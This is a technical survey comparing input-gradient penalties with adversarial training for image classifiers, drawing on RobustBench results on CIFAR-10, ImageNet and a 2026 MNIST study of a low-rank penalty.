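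*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks a Swin-L transformer first on ImageNet at 4/255, with 59.68% robust and 78.62% clean accuracy. The model was trained with MIMIR, which pretrains a network to reconstruct images from masked and attacked versions, then trains it adversarially.

The ten top-ranked CIFAR-10 networks all use adversarial training, sometimes with a second network or an added operator, and none relies on a penalty on input derivatives. Several use TRADES, which adds a penalty, but computing it requires an attack. The highest-ranked sensitivity penalty is LLR, in 69th place.

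Penalties do better on ImageNet, where Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' gradient-penalized networks are 13th and 15th:

| Architecture | Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | Gradient penalty | 77.76% | 51.56% |
| Swin-B | Adversarial training | 76.16% | 56.16% |
| Swin-L | Gradient penalty | 79.36% | 53.82% |
| Swin-L | Adversarial training | 78.92% | 59.56% |

The larger network made both methods more robust but widened the gap between them from 4.6 points to 5.7. The penalized Swin-L still has higher clean accuracy than every other robust network on the list except an ensemble of two networks.

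Croce and colleagues accept defences that generally have non-zero input gradients, no randomness and no optimization loop at test time. A penalized network normally meets all three conditions, so the benchmark's rules do not explain why penalties are rare. But developers have to submit their networks, and many penalties in the literature have no entry. According to Bunzel, the newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024, so the leaderboard may also lack the best recent networks, both penalized and adversarially trained.

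### Data, model size and training objective

LLR is 21 points behind the best CIFAR-10 network, but that network is much larger and was trained with hundreds of millions of extra images. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) likewise attributes the CIFAR-10 records of the time to 50 million extra images, and strong ImageNet results to larger models. Pairs of leaderboard entries from similar experiments roughly show how much each factor contributes. In each of the first three comparisons below, both networks come from the same paper.

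| What changes | What stays the same | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No extra images → extra images | WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14% → 65.87% |
| WideResNet-34-20 → 70-16 | No extra images | 56.82% → 57.14% |
| WideResNet-28-10 → 70-16 | 100 million synthetic images | 63.38% → 66.10% |
| Older training loss → newer one | WideResNet-28-10, 20 million synthetic images | 67.31% → 67.73% |

Extra images added the most, nearly 9 points. A larger network helped much more with extra data, although the two size comparisons start from different networks. The newer loss, a modified measure of the divergence between clean and attacked predictions, added only 0.4 points.

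Older objectives and recipes have lower robust accuracy. Among WideResNet-34-10 networks trained without extra images, the original PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues reaches 44.04%, TRADES reaches 53.08%, and the best reaches 58.04%. The best of these is a fairer comparison for LLR, which used a WideResNet-40-8 and no extra images, with a gap of 5 points instead of 21. No CIFAR-10 entry combines a sensitivity penalty with millions of synthetic images, so the leaderboard has no data on whether penalties would gain as much from them as adversarial training does.

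### Cheap forms of adversarial training

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) introduced free adversarial training, which repeats each batch several times. On each repeat, one backward pass computes both the weight gradient and the input gradient, so training updates the weights and the perturbation together. The next batch starts from the last perturbation. With 8 repeats per batch and an eighth as many epochs, the total number of passes is the same as in ordinary training. The drawback is that the weights change between attack steps, so each step attacks a slightly different network.

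*You Only Propagate Once* (2019) saves time by repeating most attack steps in the first layer only. Fast adversarial training is the random-start FGSM method of Wong and colleagues. RobustBench gives the following results for these methods on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Architecture | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.11% | 41.47% |
| Fast adversarial training | PreActResNet-18 | 83.34% | 43.21% |
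| FGSM and GradAlign | PreActResNet-18 | 79.84% | 43.93% |
| PGD-7, Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| You Only Propagate Once | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.20% | 44.83% |

All of these networks are more robust than the published CURE network. Fast adversarial training beats it by 4.7 points with 4 passes per batch, compared with CURE's 8 to 10, although Qin and colleagues' better-trained version of CURE would probably close most of that gap.

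The leaderboard also includes a Jacobian-regularized network with 0.26% robust accuracy. Its training makes the Jacobian resemble a natural image instead of making it small, so the result is not evidence against the Frobenius penalty.

Two attack steps are often enough for adversarial training on ImageNet. *You Only Propagate Once* has no ImageNet entry, but in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), a large transformer, XCiT-L12, did worse than a smaller one under APGD-CE after single-step training. Training with two steps raised its AutoAttack accuracy to 47.60%, above the smaller network's 45.24%. Singh, Croce and Hein also used two-step attacks in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, starting from pretrained weights. Their ConvNeXt-B, with a modified first stage, has 56.14% robust accuracy, compared with 51.56% for the gradient-penalized Swin-B. By the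 pass count, each of its training batches takes a fifth more computation than a batch with the gradient penalty, though the architectures and training schedules differ.

Whether a gradient penalty appears to beat adversarial training can depend on the baseline. For adversarially trained Swin-B networks at 4/255, Croce and colleagues list results of 38.30% and 56.16%, and *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* cites another of 47.42% from a network trained without strong data augmentation. The gradient penalty beats the two lower results. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared it with the strongest recipe, so their 4.5-point deficit is more informative than a win over an older baseline would have been.

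### Adding a penalty to adversarial training

A penalty can also supplement an attack. Using double backpropagation to penalize the gradient at the attacked image adds about three passes, so FGSM with a penalty takes about seven, one more than PGD-2. The combination is worth considering only where a second attack step is not enough, as with GradAlign at 16/255.

Adding a penalty helps less when the attacks are stronger. The gradient penalty that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues added to their PGD-3 network barely raised its robust accuracy. Pan's combination takes less computation because its penalties on the logits don't require double backpropagation.

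### A penalty that needs no input derivatives

In August 2026, *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* introduced a penalty for ReLU networks that never differentiates with respect to the input. It uses the changes that the ReLUs make during the forward pass:

1. At each hidden layer, subtract the values before the ReLU from the values after it. For the values (1, −0.5), the difference is (0, 0.5).
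2. Carry this difference through the remaining layers with their ReLUs left out, which gives a change φ in the logits.
3. Multiply φ by a random number between −1 and 1 and add it to the network's logits.
4. Penalize the cross-entropy between the new prediction and the original one.

The forward pass takes longer, but the weight update needs only one ordinary backward pass. On MNIST, an epoch took 12.7 seconds, equivalent to about 2.8 PGD steps, compared with 110.5 seconds for PGD-40 and 7.8 seconds for PGD-1.

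Carrying the same differences backwards through the earlier layers gives seven directions in the 784-dimensional input space. Removing these directions from AutoAttack's perturbations reduced the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it only to about 25.4%. The directions therefore account for much of the network's vulnerability, even though they do not depend on the correct label.

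The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack. The ℓ2 budgets are percentages of each image's norm, and the PGD networks trained at 7.5%.

| Budget | Undefended | Low-rank penalty | PGD-3 | PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 2% | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| ℓ2, 7.5% | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.15% | 96.64% |
| ℓ2, 15% | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |
| ℓ∞, 0.10 | 25.00% | 70.05% | 86.47% | 88.67% |

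The penalty matches PGD training at small budgets, which the paper emphasizes, but the undefended network is only 0.4 points behind at 2%, so there is little robustness to gain there. Larger budgets are a better test, and at these the penalty achieves 70% to 80% of PGD-40's improvement over the undefended network. The absolute gap between the penalty and PGD-40 widens because the penalty's directions describe the network only near the clean image, and a larger perturbation switches more ReLUs on or off.

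All the experiments use MNIST, and none of the networks keeps useful accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The method also needed tuning, since fixed penalty settings lowered clean accuracy by one or two points. The reported network had the highest validation accuracy of 25 random starts, and the time per epoch does not account for training all 25.
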